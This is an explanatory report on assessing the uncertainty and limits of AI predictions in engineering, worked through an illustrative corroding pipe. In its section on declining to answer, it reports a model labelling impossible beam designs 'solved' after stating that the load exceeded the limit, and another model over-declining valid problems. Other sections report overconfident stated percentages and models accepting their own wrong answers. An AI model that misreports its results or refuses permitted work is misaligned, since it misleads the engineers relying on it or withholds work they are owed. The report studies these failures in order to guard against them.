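Neither 0.14% nor 5.3% settles whether the pipe passes until someone decides how much risk to accept. A decision rule sets out how uncertainty counts when someone states that an item meets a requirement. The main guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) has republished. According to OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the probability that an item meets a lower limit, assuming a normal distribution, is

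probability of conformity = Φ((best estimate − limit) ÷ standard uncertainty)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a standard function in spreadsheets. For 95%, the best estimate must exceed the limit by 1.645 standard uncertainties.

Under simple acceptance, the simplest rule, an item passes if the best estimate of its value is within the limit. A result exactly on the limit then passes with a 50% chance of being wrong. People who use this rule usually also cap the uncertainty. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains why a simple acceptance criterion cannot be a valid decision rule on its own.

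A guard band reduces the risk by making the acceptance limit stricter than the requirement. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, lists several guard band widths as multiples of the expanded uncertainty. The table applies four rules to the pipe by subtracting the guard band from the predicted 7.0 mm and comparing the result with 6.0 mm.

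| Standard uncertainties subtracted | Highest risk of passing a wall that is too thin | Rate uncertainty 0.06 | Rate uncertainty 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple acceptance) | 50% | 7.00 mm, pass | 7.00 mm, pass |
| 1.645 | 5% | 6.45 mm, pass | 5.98 mm, fail |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.33 mm, pass | 5.76 mm, fail |
| 3 | 0.13% | 5.99 mm, fail | 5.14 mm, fail |

Under simple acceptance, the pipe passes whatever the uncertainty, so the result would never show that the AI system had understated the uncertainty. Even with the stated uncertainty, the pipe passes three rules and fails the fourth by less than 0.01 mm. Anyone who chose the rule after seeing the prediction could therefore decide whether the pipe passes. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, and a plant should likewise choose its rule before it runs the AI system.

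A wider guard band lowers the chance of false acceptance, which here means leaving a thin wall in service, but raises the chance of false rejection, which means inspecting a sound pipe early. OIML points out that moving the acceptance limit cannot in general minimise both at once. The band can go outside the limit when a false rejection is the greater harm. In OIML's example of a 100 km/h speed limit and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%, the police must measure 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding.

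ILAC also describes a rule with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties and a rate uncertainty of 0.12, the pipe would need a predicted thickness of 7.24 mm to pass outright. At 7.0 mm it gets a conditional pass, meaning the best estimate meets the limit but the margin is too small for the agreed risk.

JCGM 106 covers measured properties. Its arithmetic also works for a predicted thickness, but a laboratory's uncertainty is normally based on calibrations and a documented evaluation, while the AI system's uncertainty of 0.06 may be based on neither. The calculation still produces a statement that an inspector can check later: "In 5 years, the wall will be at least 6.45 mm thick, with a probability of 95%."

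### Counting how often the intervals hold

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For intervals, the basic test is coverage, the share that contain the true value. Suppose a supplier has 200 corrosion predictions with 90% intervals, and inspectors have since measured the losses. If 150 of the intervals contain the measured loss, the coverage is 75%.

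Chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall. If the true coverage were 90%, about 180 of the 200 intervals would contain the loss, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.2. A count of 150 is about seven standard deviations below that. With only 20 predictions, 15 successes would also give 75%, but a model with 90% coverage would do that badly or worse about 4% of the time.

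The result also shows roughly how much to widen the intervals. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre and 75% within 1.15. The true standard uncertainty is therefore about 1.645 ÷ 1.15, or 1.43, times the stated one. For the illustrative pipe, this correction raises the rate's uncertainty from 0.06 to 0.086 mm a year and the chance of a thin wall from 0.14% to 1.4%. If the true uncertainty were twice the stated one, only about 59% of the 90% intervals would contain the loss, and a test of this size would easily reveal it.

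The tester has to allow for uncertainty in the inspectors' measurements. If each thickness reading has an independent standard uncertainty of 0.15 mm, a corrosion rate calculated from two readings taken 5 years apart has a standard uncertainty of 0.042 mm a year. Even if a model's stated standard uncertainty of 0.06 mm a year were exactly right, its 90% intervals would then contain only 82% of the measured rates. The tester can remove this bias by widening the intervals to include the measurement uncertainty before counting how many measured rates fall inside them.

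Coverage alone is also easy to achieve with useless intervals. A model that always predicted a rate between 0 and 5 mm a year would nearly always be right. The Winkler score prevents this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the interval misses the truth

Here α is the permitted share of misses, so for a 90% interval the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. If the true rate is 0.33 mm a year, an interval from 0.10 to 0.30 scores 0.20 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.80, whereas the interval from 0 to 5 scores 5.

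### Testing stated percentages

When a model gives a confidence percentage with each answer, a tester can group the answers by percentage and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. If answers marked about 90% are right 75% of the time, that group is plotted about 15 percentage points below the diagonal.

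Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points on average, but it does not show which is higher. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident.

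ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 82% confidence, of which 92 are right, and another 100 with 88% confidence, of which 78 are right. In a single group from 80 to 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the group at 85% gives an ECE of 0.10 and shows that the answers with higher confidence were less often right. Even when the ECE is low, the stated confidence may not be useful. A model that is right 79% of the time and attaches "79%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its percentages don't help anyone choose which answers to check.

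The Brier score avoids groups altogether. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer's true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on the model's stated confidence, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*, so exaggerated confidence cannot improve the model's expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

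ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%. However, a model that was right 75% of the time and always stated 75% would also score 0.1875. The Brier score therefore mixes confidence calibration with accuracy and the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, and an engineer should look at the reliability diagram as well.

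### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build intervals with a known coverage, whether or not the model's own uncertainty is any good. For the corrosion model, it would work as follows:

1. Collect 99 past predictions for pipes that the developers did not use to build the model, with the rates that inspectors later measured.
2. For each pipe, calculate the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
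3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the desired coverage by one more than the number of errors, and round up: 0.90 × 100 = 90.
5. Take the 90th smallest error, and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction.

If the 90th smallest error were 0.15 mm a year, the 90% interval for the illustrative rate would run from 0.05 to 0.35 mm a year. The AI system's stated uncertainty gives a narrower interval, from 0.10 to 0.30 mm a year.

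The method works because, if the new pipe is no different in kind from the other 99, its unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are ordered from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true rate whenever that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability that it does is 90%. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the model is poor, although a poor model will have large errors and therefore wide intervals.

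The method needs a small change for models that state their own interval for each case. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the error is the distance by which the truth falls outside the stated interval, and is negative if the truth falls inside. The method then moves both ends of every new interval outwards by the chosen error, or inwards if that error is negative.

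The argument about ranks assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new case could equally have been any of the others. Ordinary plant data can violate this assumption. Inspectors measure suspicious pipes more often, so the 99 errors may come mostly from bad pipes. If all 99 readings come from one pipe, they share its peculiarities and do not represent the rest of the plant. A new fluid or corrosion inhibitor can also make old errors irrelevant, as can any input outside the range the developers tested.

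Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over cases. Suppose 80% of the pipes are straight and 20% have bends. If the intervals contain the true rate for 97.5% of the straight pipes and 60% of the bends, the overall coverage is exactly 90%. For an engineer responsible for a bend, the intervals are much less reliable than the 90% suggests. Calculating the intervals for bends from past errors on bends alone would solve this, but it requires data from enough bends. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past errors. With a set of 99 errors, the coverage achieved typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

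Conformal prediction needs more data to support a smaller risk. A 90% interval needs at least 9 past errors, and a 99% interval at least 99. Supporting the illustrative 0.14% in this way, without assuming a normal distribution, would take about 700. Few plants have that many comparable predictions with measured outcomes, so at most plants a figure like 0.14% will depend on an assumption about rare errors.

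### How good language models' stated confidence is

Epstein and colleagues asked language models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, with intervals at several levels of confidence. The 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence barely improved coverage. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer in 63% of cases at the 90% level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at the 99% level. Conformal adjustment, based on 500 separate questions, brought coverage close to the target. Newer systems have replaced the small, cheap models tested, but the experiment shows that a "99%" interval can be hardly more likely to contain the answer than a "90%" one.

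Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on some easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people. In one task, which resembled a remaining-life estimate, the models predicted a person's age at death from sex and current age, and stated the probability that the prediction was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, but the true figure, calculated from US life tables, was 9.6%. The five models trained to reason before answering were better calibrated on this task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models, so poor calibration is not inherent in language models.

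Results in other fields also vary. In *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), GLM-4-32B gave its highest confidence rating on 81.4% of questions and usually overestimated how often it was right. DeepSeek's accuracy closely matched its confidence at the upper ratings, but it was underconfident at the lower ones. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports a better result on Brazilian university entrance examinations, where answers that models marked as low in uncertainty were right more than 90% of the time and accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose.

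One explanation for the poor results is that a stated percentage is just more generated text (*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, 2026). The model has learned how people express confidence, which is not the same as how often it is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, while the probabilities they assign to tokens separate right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models represent their likely accuracy internally, but that this representation is almost unrelated to the percentage they state. This fits the results of Steyvers and colleagues.

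*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers can improve the percentages models state. It traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components, and adjusting those components substantially improved calibration. An engineering company that buys access to a model usually cannot make such adjustments, but it can record stated percentages and outcomes for one type of task and use the record to interpret new percentages. If answers marked 90% have been right 75% of the time, the company should treat the next such answer as having a 75% chance of being right, however confident its wording, until the supplier changes the model.

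### Asking the same question many times

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and see how much the answers vary. If 20 runs give corrosion rates from 0.12 to 0.31 mm a year, a single answer of 0.20 is less certain than it looks. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only part of the range of plausible answers on each run. They prove that if this is so, combining the ends of the intervals from many runs recovers the full range.

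The proof assumes random variation between runs, so it does not cover an error that every run repeats. If the model always reads the limit for the wrong grade of steel, 20 runs will give the same wrong answer. Close agreement between runs is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is right, although wide variation is a good reason to distrust it.

### Declining to answer

A model can also express low confidence by abstaining. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Half the problems were impossible because the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk. The researchers knew each limit exactly and asked for it in separate questions to check that the models could calculate it. The table shows results for five of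 the models.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Valid problems wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 |

The best models handled these problems almost perfectly, and Opus 5.5 also rejected every flawed problem in a finer test, which included loads only 0.01% over the limit. Opus 5 calculated the limits precisely but still accepted beams loaded 10 to 30% beyond their collapse load. In some replies, it stated that the load exceeded the limit but gave the status "solved". A program that read only the status would have passed the design on. Part of the difficulty was an unstated assumption about the beam's strength at its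 middle support, but Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams after the researchers stated the assumption and declared the data exact.

The researchers then tried a prompt with a scoring rule that gave one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for declining. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above 90%. With this prompt, Opus 5 rejected all 18 impossible disks without declining any valid one, but Haiku 5.5 declined 16 of the 20 valid beams. A model can reject more impossible problems just by declining more often, so a test of abstention has to include valid problems. When a model declines a valid problem, people must do that work instead.

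Models did better on new designs when the researchers asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beams it received, and neither rejected a valid design. Both had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for a full answer. Changing the options for a full answer was less reliable. In an earlier experiment, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, let four models label a problem "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones.

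For the illustrative pipe, the equivalent is to ask whether the wall will still be at least 6.0 mm thick in 5 years, and with what probability, before asking for an inspection date. Ordinary software should then compare the predicted thickness with the limit under the agreed decision rule, so that a status of "solved" cannot override a failed comparison.

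## Stating limits, assumptions and omissions

The 0.14% chance that the illustrative wall will be too thin in 5 years applies only while the pipe operates under the conditions the model assumed. Suppose that after one year the plant switches to a more corrosive feedstock (the raw material it processes), and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.50 mm a year. The wall would be 7.8 mm thick at the switch and would reach 6.0 mm after another 3.6 years, about five months before the inspection. The wall would therefore be too thin by the inspection even if the model was right about the old feedstock.

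The overall risk therefore depends on how likely the conditions are to hold:

chance of a thin wall = (chance the conditions hold × risk if they hold) + (chance they fail × risk if they fail)

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a new feedstock, and that the wall would then have a 30% chance of becoming too thin (both figures are invented). The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.14% + 0.05 × 30%, or 1.6%, nearly 12 times the stated 0.14%. An instruction to tell the inspection engineer before the feedstock changes would remove most of this risk, while a more precise corrosion model for the old feedstock would hardly reduce it.

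### Why "AI can make mistakes" is not enough

A general disclaimer appears with every answer, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and it can't help readers tell which answers are wrong. Most readers also already know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general reminders about mistakes but liked instructions to check the results. Some also wanted to know how to check, how often AI is wrong and which kinds of answer are more reliable.

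The evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that contradicted their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% with one. They gave the advice little weight either way, and the statistical uncertainty was too large to rule out a moderate effect. Making disclaimers more prominent may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found no significant benefit from bold type or a banner, though with only 52 participants.

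Warnings reduced errors in experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a simulated AI system that was always wrong about one type of sample. On that type, people who knew nothing about the system's accuracy made errors 29% of the time, compared with 20% for people who had read that the system was right 80% of the time and 13% for people who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time. In a second experiment, a general warning reduced errors from about 30% to 17%. In a third, people with a warning and AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

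The warnings probably helped because participants could already do the task well unaided. They only had to judge whether a sample contained more dark cells or light ones, so a reminder to look was enough. An engineer cannot determine a corrosion rate by looking at the screen, and needs to know which conditions to check.

### The fields of a limitation statement

A usable statement has seven fields. The last column fills them in for the illustrative pipe, with invented details.

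| Field | What it prevents | Illustrative pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Someone reuses the answer for another decision | Proposing the next inspection date for this pipe, but not raising its pressure |
| Range of inputs tested | Someone applies the model to cases it has no record on | Carbon steel, grade A106-B; crude oil with up to 1% water; 40 to 80 °C |
| Assumptions | A false premise goes unnoticed | The wall corrodes evenly, and the 8.0 mm reading comes from its thinnest part |
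| Known failure cases | Engineers rediscover an old error | The model predicts too little corrosion at bends |
| Excluded questions | Readers take silence as good news | Cracks, welds and corrosion of the outer surface |
| Conditions that void the result | The answer outlives the situation it describes | The feedstock changes, the pressure rises or the temperature leaves the tested range |
| Expiry date or trigger | Nobody looks at the answer again | An engineer confirms the conditions every 12 months; a new reading, code edition or model version triggers an earlier review |

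An assumption may already be false, so someone should check it before relying on the result, whereas a voiding condition is a possible later event that someone has to watch for. If a new feedstock would void the result, the plant should put that condition in its procedure for approving process changes. The people who order the feedstock will see it there, but they probably never open inspection files.

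Many suppliers will struggle to fill in the tested range. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) found that most machine-learning models in the field lack an explicit domain of applicability, the set of inputs for which their predictions are reliable. If a supplier doesn't know the range, "Not known" is the honest entry and a good reason to give the model less influence.

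Average accuracy does not show where a model fails either. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (2026) reports larger errors at the highest corrosion rates, where data were scarce. The model's 90% intervals also widened there, which gives the reader some warning.

Limitation statements need testing, and developers can do this by deliberately searching for failures. In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this for a model that predicts the forces between atoms. They started from the claim that it was reliable for materials containing elements up to atomic number 83. On the 47th of 200 attempts, the search found a large error for brass, an alloy of copper and zinc. The revised bounds lowered the limit to 70, which would still admit copper (29) and zinc (30), but they also required a band gap, an electronic property that metals lack.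 The revised bounds still had a precision of only 7.2% (roughly, the share of materials inside them that the model got right), compared with 6.8% for a much looser set.

### Detecting an input outside the tested range

The simplest method compares each input with the lowest and highest values tested. It would flag a pipe at 95 °C but misses unusual combinations. If the tests covered hot, dry oil and cool, wet oil, then hot, wet oil would pass both the temperature and water checks.

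A value in the middle of the training range can also be far from any training example. *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes models that correct hardness measurements. The researchers trained them on two steels, with hardnesses of 2.00 and 6.49 gigapascals, and tested them on a third at 3.61. A bounds check on hardness would have accepted the third steel, yet models based on decision trees were wrong by 24% on average. A simple linear model and two networks with built-in physical constraints were wrong by only 6 to 7%.

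Distance measures compare the new case with individual tested cases. A basic version divides the difference in each input by that input's typical spread, then combines the results:

distance = √(sum of (difference ÷ spread)²)

Suppose the pipe runs at 78 °C with 0.9% water, and the nearest tested case had 60 °C and 0.5%. Both inputs are within the tested limits. If the spreads are 10 °C and 0.2%, the inputs differ from the tested case by 1.8 and 2.0 spreads, so the distance is √(1.8² + 2.0²), or 2.7. If 95% of the cases in the developers' own tests had a distance below 1.5, software should flag this one. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a related method that estimates how densely the training data surround the new case, which can reveal a gap in the middle of the data.

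*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) reports that both the predictions and their stated uncertainties became less reliable as distance increased. The researchers set a distance cutoff and gave materials beyond it low priority for compute-intensive follow-up calculations.

Distance measures easily catch inputs that are very different from the training data, but they can score unfamiliar inputs that resemble it as familiar, according to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance measure to detect pictures of dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had learned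 features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs and cats are much alike on those features. Similarly, if the corrosion model has no input for chloride, any distance measure based on the model's inputs will score a feedstock with twice the chloride as familiar.

A third method is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used five networks to predict the behaviour of plasma in fusion machines. Errors were larger where the networks disagreed more, but the resulting uncertainty intervals were still too narrow for the most extreme cases. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) found that disagreement tracked accuracy within the tested range, but outside that range it often levelled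 off or fell as the errors grew. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains how this can happen. Beyond the data, networks of a common type all continue the trend as a straight line in the same direction, so they make nearly the same wrong predictions.

Running all three checks makes sense because each catches some cases that the others miss. A flag from any of them is a good reason to stop and investigate. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence, so the engineer should still ask the operators what has changed at the plant, including changes that no sensor records.

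### Recording what the search left out

A reviewer can find errors in a list of requirements by looking up each one, but this won't reveal any requirements missing from the list. One manufacturer broke a rule that, by its own account, had never appeared in its AI system's output.

The record therefore has to describe the search as well as its results. For the pipe in our example, it might read: "The search, made on the day of the AI run, covered the chapters on wall thickness and inspection in the current edition of the design code, and revision 6 of the plant's inspection procedure. It did not cover local regulations, the insurer's conditions, or inspection reports on paper." Someone can then accept the task of searching each missing source or knowingly decline it.

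Editions matter because a correct citation can go out of date overnight. *Building Product Specifications published* (2025), from New Zealand's building ministry, MBIE, announced new editions of 16 documents that set out ways to comply with the country's Building Code. Masterspec, which produces specifications for building designers, told its users that they could keep using the previous versions until 31 July 2026 and that the new ones had different numbering. An AI answer that cited the previous versions would have been usable in July but out of date in August. Two weeks after the deadline, MBIE's *Have your say on Building Product Specifications* (2026) invited comments on a second amendment to the product specifications first published with the new editions.

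Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of what is still missing. Ecologists use the same method to count animals:

estimated total = found by search A × found by search B ÷ found by both

Suppose one search finds 20 requirements, another finds 18, and 15 appear in both. The estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24. The two searches together found 23, so about one is missing. If only 9 appeared in both, the estimate would be 40, with 11 missing. The method assumes the searches are independent. Two runs of the same model on the same documents tend to miss the same items, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

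### When "undecided" is the right output

An output should be labelled "undecided" when plausible answers to an open question lead to different decisions. For example, if the plant requires 95% confidence, the illustrative 5-year interval passes with the stated uncertainty of the corrosion rate but fails with twice that uncertainty. If the supplier has no test results showing which uncertainty is closer to the truth, the recommendation is undecided. If both uncertainties gave the same result under the plant's decision rule, calling the recommendation undecided would only cause delay.

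The same applies when an input lies outside the tested range and nobody has other evidence, or when the search missed a source that could contain a stricter requirement. The entry should state what would settle the question, who will obtain it and which inspection date applies in the meantime, because the pipe keeps corroding while people wait. Software should also allow the status "undecided", since users have to guess if a form accepts only "pass" or "fail".

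### Attaching an expiry date to evidence

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, propose a formal scheme for software design decisions:

1. Each claim gets a level. L0 is a conjecture, L1 has passed a check of its logic, and L2 has passed a practical test. The level caps the claim's reliability score at 35%, 75% or 100%.
2. A decision's score equals the lowest score among the claims it depends on.
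3. Each piece of evidence has a "valid until" date. After that date its score falls to 10% and the software sends an alert.
4. The team then renews the evidence, waives the expiry with written reasons, or retires the decision.

In one of the paper's examples, the choice of a database depends on a speed test (95%), a traffic forecast (70%) and the supplier's documentation (90%). The average is 85%, but the scheme gives 70%, the lowest of the three. This directs attention to the forecast, and for the illustrative pipe it would direct attention to the corrosion rate.

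The lowest-score rule can overstate confidence, although Gilda and Gilda call it conservative. If the three scores were independent probabilities and the decision needed all three claims to be true, the decision's chance of being sound would be 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60%, which is lower than the 70% the rule gives. The rule can also understate confidence, as they acknowledge, when several independent pieces of evidence support the same claim. The score is more useful for finding the weakest claim than for measuring confidence.

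The evidence for the scheme is thin. The authors audited 62 decisions from two of their own projects and found that 14, or 23%, had expired evidence within two months. Teams had already discovered 12 of these during incidents or while reworking code, and the audit found the other two. But the authors chose the validity periods themselves, mostly 45 or 60 days, and shorter periods would have produced more expired evidence. They had no data on when the decisions actually became wrong. Their claim that alerts would have caught all 14 is true by definition, because an alert goes out on the date the evidence expires.

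The authors argue, but do not demonstrate, that the alerts would have prevented incidents. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after an update activated code unused for nine years, but they do not claim that their scheme would have prevented the loss.

The expiry date and the three possible responses are still worth adopting, because they take little effort. In another of the paper's examples, a team waived an expired speed test until 1 March because a software upgrade was due in February. That waiver had a reason and its own end date, as every waiver should. For physical equipment, a trigger is usually better than a date, since the feedstock could change tomorrow or never. The date is still useful in case nobody reports the trigger. Gilda and Gilda accept that trivial, easily reversed decisions don't need any of this.

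### Six questions for reviewing an answer

A post on the community site of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) proposes a simpler tool, a one-page note that answers six questions and accompanies an AI answer whenever someone reuses it. The table compares these questions with the records described above.

| Question | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|
| What is the claim, in one sentence? | The split into separate statements |
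| What is the exact source, with its revision, date and location? | Provenance record |
| Where does the claim apply, and where does it not? | Permitted use, tested range, excluded questions |
| What are the main assumptions, and what would change the conclusion? | Assumptions, voiding conditions |
| If sources disagree, which one wins and why? | None |
| Which check will someone make before reuse, and who owns it? | None |

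An answer that fails these questions stays a draft. The last two questions are good additions to the seven fields, especially the one about a named owner, because a check without an owner is unlikely to happen. The note has no place for known failure cases, an expiry date or unsearched sources. IET's post reports no trial of the method, so the case for it is that it is sensible and takes little effort.

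Its suggested rule of following the newest revision in a conflict needs an exception for projects where an older edition still applies. In New Zealand, both old and new versions were acceptable for a year, and a contract or permit may name an older edition.

The post recommends starting with the source and the check, then adding the other questions where the consequences justify them. It also warns that writing the note can become an empty routine. The six questions are enough for most outputs, and the full limitation statement can be reserved for consequential recommendations.

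### Putting the decisive conditions first

Even a good limitation statement may go unread if it is long, and a busy engineer who sees seven fields on every output will soon skip them. It is better to begin the statement with the few conditions that could reverse the decision than to shorten it, because a reviewer may need the information that would be cut.

A calculation can identify them. The table assumes that the plant requires 95% confidence. It shows how much each figure would have to change, with the others unchanged, for the illustrative 5-year interval to fail to meet that requirement.

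| Figure | Value used | Value at which the interval fails |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion rate | 0.20 mm a year | 0.29 mm a year |
| Standard uncertainty of the rate | 0.06 mm a year | 0.12 mm a year |
| Minimum thickness | 6.0 mm | 6.45 mm |
| Measured thickness | 8.0 mm | 7.55 mm |

The measured thickness would have to be wrong by three times its standard uncertainty, so its details can go further down. A new feedstock could easily raise the corrosion rate to 0.29. By the simple formula for a pipe under pressure, the minimum thickness would reach 6.45 mm if the design pressure rose by only 7.5%. The statement could therefore begin:

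> The next inspection can wait 5 years only if the feedstock and pressure stay the same. The inspection engineer needs to know before either is changed. The supplier has not shown that the uncertainty of the corrosion rate is as small as stated. If it is twice the stated value, 5 years is too long.

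## Checking an output against independent evidence

The limitation statement for the illustrative pipe leaves the corrosion rate in doubt. To check the rate, the engineer could ask the AI system to review its own work, ask a second system, redo the arithmetic or look for another measurement of the wall. Only another measurement would add information about how fast this pipe is corroding.

### What makes a check independent

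An independent check uses different data and a different method from the output it tests, and is unlikely to make the same errors. Shared data are the easiest to notice. If the inspector measured the wrong pipe, every program that uses the 8.0 mm reading will be wrong in the same way. A shared method can also mislead, since two engineers who both apply the straight-pipe formula to a bend can agree on the wrong thickness. Shared errors are harder to notice, because two models with different developers and code can still have learned the same misconception from the same websites.

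A useful test of a check is whether its result would change if the output were wrong in a specific way. If it wouldn't, passing the check is no evidence against that error (the likelihood ratio is 1). For example, redoing the division 2.0 ÷ 0.20 gives 10 years whether or not the pipe loses 0.20 mm a year, so it tests the arithmetic but not the rate.

### Asking the same model again

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself than when another model had, after adjustment for how lenient each model was in general and how easy each model's errors were to accept.

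When a model that had answered a question wrongly was asked it again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases, even though it couldn't see its earlier answer.

Models that reason before answering make fewer errors but are more likely to repeat the ones they do make. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without any other change. Each answered every problem eight times. On difficult science questions with four options, two wrong answers to the same question matched 74 to 77% of the time with reasoning on and 61 to 65% with it off. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across five sets of problems, reasoning still cut the share that a model usually got wrong from 37% to 14%.

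Jin and colleagues had more success when they replaced "Is this answer correct?" with a narrower question. They identified a visible feature that would differ between the proposed answer and a rival one, then asked the model to report that feature without showing it either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. Likewise, for the illustrative pipe, "What did earlier inspections of this wall measure?" is a better question than "Is 0.20 mm a year correct?", because its answer could contradict the prediction.

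The wording of the prompt also affects how many errors a model finds. Park and colleagues planted errors in explanations and had models look for them. The models found 31% of the missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error. With either prompt, they wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. An engineer using a model as a checker should therefore list the types of error to look for, especially omissions, which were the hardest for all the models to detect.

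### Asking a different model

A model from another company may still make the same errors as the model being checked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined errors across more than 350 models. In one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

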